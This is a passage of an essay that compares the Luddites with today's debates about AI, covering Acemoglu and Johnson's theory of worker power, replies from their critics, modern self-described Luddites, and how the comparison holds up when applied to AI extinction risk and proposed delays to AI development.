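Acemoglu and Johnson, both at MIT, argue that whether workers gain from a machine "depends on who has power". They begin with the difference between average and marginal output. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much one more worker would add, and a machine can reduce that amount while raising average output per worker.

Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add another ten. A factory then makes 300 yards a day with five people minding the looms, and a sixth would add almost nothing. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 60, but the owner has less reason to hire another worker. This result is not inevitable, because cheaper cloth may sell so well that the owner opens more factories, or the new technology may create tasks that only people can do.

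Even then, Acemoglu and Johnson argue, workers need some way to claim a share. Before 1832 fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. Factory owners agreed not to hire people who had left another local employer, and the government did nothing about it. Wages improved after about 1850, when railways and heavy industry were creating new kinds of work and when unions and the right to vote were spreading. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from workers' power.

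Critics dispute both the facts and the explanation. In his Noahpinion *Book review* of *Power and Progress*, the 2023 book in which Acemoglu and Johnson set out the theory, Noah Smith points out that China and Bangladesh industrialised with descendants of the same textile machines while wages soared in China and incomes tripled in Bangladesh. China is a difficult case for the argument about power because its workers had neither free elections nor independent unions. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that an industry selling to the whole world can hire more people than its machines replace, but that would mean workers can sometimes gain a great deal without much power.

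Others think British workers gained sooner. A review of the same book for the Cato Institute cites the historian Emma Griffin, who argues that steady industrial jobs helped ordinary families very early. One sign is that townspeople were marrying younger by the end of the eighteenth century, which the review attributes to rising incomes. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves report that estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on which wages and prices a historian uses.

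Robert Atkinson of ITIF makes a different point about the same period in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025). He cites research finding that output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830. Even at 0.4 percent, it would have risen by only 27 percent in sixty years, so owners had no vast new wealth to withhold. This is a good reply to anyone who explains low wages entirely by greed. Atkinson weakens it by also arguing that the phrase "Engels's pause" is suspect because of the harm done by Engels's followers. That harm has no bearing on wages, and Robert Allen named the pause.

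None of these writers denies that British workers eventually became much richer. That long-run gain is a strong reason not to abandon a useful machine, but it leaves open what a government should do for the people who lose their trade in the meantime. Acemoglu and Johnson do not want to stop AI either. They want developers to design it to give workers new tasks and better information, and they want workers to have more bargaining power. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which they help direct, holds that workers would need that power even if AI did create new tasks.

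Smith doubts that anyone can steer technology this way. The telegraph put messengers out of work and created jobs for operators, and he sees no reliable way to predict which effect will be larger. This is a serious problem for a regulator who has to approve one machine and discourage another, but less of one for a union, which can bargain over pay and hours after the machine arrives.

### People who take the name today

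Atkinson writes that "today's neo-Luddite, anti-corporate activists" want to slow AI, if not stop it. Most people who now call themselves Luddites, or praise the Luddites as a model, ask for something else.

In a 1984 essay, Thomas Pynchon made a complaint about the ownership of machines that is close to what later admirers of the Luddites would say. Besides objecting to C. P. Snow's use of the word "Luddite", he argued that people's feelings about machines had never been simple horror. People had lived with machines for centuries, and had watched them become "the property of men who did not work, only owned and hired". *Economists Being Economists*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes this passage. Pynchon's essay proposed no policy.

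Gavin Mueller comes nearest to Atkinson's description. In his 2021 book *Breaking Things at Work*, he argued for slowing technological change so that workers could organise against their employers. Jathan Sadowski, a researcher in Australia who calls himself a Luddite, wants people to ask whose interests each technology serves and to dismantle the harmful ones. Both would stop some technologies, but they would choose which ones by their effect on workers and the public.

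Brian Merchant, who published the Luddite history *Blood in the Machine* in 2023, told NPR that real Luddites oppose "technology being used to exploit people". In his view, a Luddite asks whether a technology will improve how people live and work or only make somebody money.

Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) makes more specific demands, including rules on how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers or creative workers, with strong protections for people in the industries most affected. It describes safety rules for developers as necessary but argues that they do not address the main question of who holds power over the system. It also calls on journalists to stop writing "hallucination" when they mean an error.

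Logan, Nichols and Garcia argue in *Teach like a Luddite* (2025) that technology meant to save teachers' time often takes up more of it, and that teachers should resist tools that don't help students learn. Williams is more resigned. He worries that AI companies are turning the shared scientific literature into private wealth, but he thinks only someone with an extreme ideological commitment would refuse to use AI under real economic pressure.

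The Luddite clubs of 2026 demand the least from other people, since a student who gives up a smartphone restricts nobody else. They have received a lot of attention. Northeastern University's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* declared a "Hot Luddite Summer".

Politicians still avoid the Luddite label. In May 2026 Senator Chris Murphy urged graduates at Wesleyan University to resist efficiency, then assured them, "I'm not a Luddite". Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026) treats his disclaimer as proof of how well a long smear campaign against the Luddites has worked.

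Apart from Mueller and Sadowski, these people mostly want a say in how others use a technology and a share of what it earns. Granting all of this need not delay the next AI model. The revised history supports them fairly well, because the knitters too were mainly disputing how employers used frames. It gives less support to people who want to prevent a certain kind of AI from being built at all. Their nearest predecessors are the croppers, whose trade could not have been saved by a wage agreement.

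### How far the comparison reaches existential risk

The croppers lost out while mill owners made money and customers got cheaper cloth. Human extinction would kill everyone, including the people who built the system and their customers. This difference changes several of the usual arguments.

Joel Mokyr accuses resisters of serving a small and selfish group, but that charge is harder to make against someone trying to prevent a disaster that would also kill the accuser. Restraint would still burden some people more than others. A healthy campaigner gives up less by waiting than a patient who needs a drug that AI might discover.

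The long-run defence of machinery doesn't apply to a technology that could cause human extinction. The weavers' grandchildren were better off, so an economist can weigh their gains against the weavers' losses. Extinction would leave no descendants to benefit and no one to compensate, whereas Parliament could have paid the croppers a pension.

But the Luddites had better evidence than people who warn that AI will cause human extinction. A knitter could see what wide frames were doing to his wages, and he knew his trade better than the judges who called him deluded. An illustrator who says that AI is taking her commissions is in much the same position. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone may be right, but is making a forecast about systems that don't yet exist and can't base it on the kind of experience the knitter had.

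The Luddites also had no vote and no legal union. Steven Vallas, a sociologist quoted by Northeastern University, thinks one lesson of their revolt is that violent conflict is inevitable when people have no democratic way to deal with large changes. Americans who want AI slowed can vote, organise and sue, so they lack the excuse for violence that the knitters' defenders sometimes offer. Some of them also run AI companies. When Dario Amodei asks for a law to slow his own industry, his closest counterpart in 1811 would be a hosier asking Parliament to restrict wide frames.

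The two causes can therefore conflict. A law that let a few large companies and a government agency decide how fast AI advances might reduce the danger of extinction, but Brookings objects to that sort of arrangement between corporations and the state. Giving workers control of an AI company would satisfy many modern Luddites, yet the workers could still build a system that nobody could control. Pynchon's essay touched on both worries and ended by predicting that the next great challenge would come when artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged. That list is close to the one that alarmed Bill Joy sixteen years later.

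### Good reasons and good policies

People can have good reasons to demand something that would do more harm than good. Ricardo thought this was true of workers who wanted the state to discourage machinery.

Admirers of the Luddites, like their opponents, sometimes judge a present-day proposal by the character of people who died long ago. Saying that we can ignore today's critics because the Luddites were wrong is a bad argument, and saying that we must heed them because the Luddites were right is no better.

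Judging a proposal means considering the danger and what waiting would achieve. Amodei's waiting period of two or three months is worth having if evaluators could find and fix a dangerous fault in that time. If they would need two years, it might achieve very little. How long they would need is a question about testing, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the Luddites were foolish.
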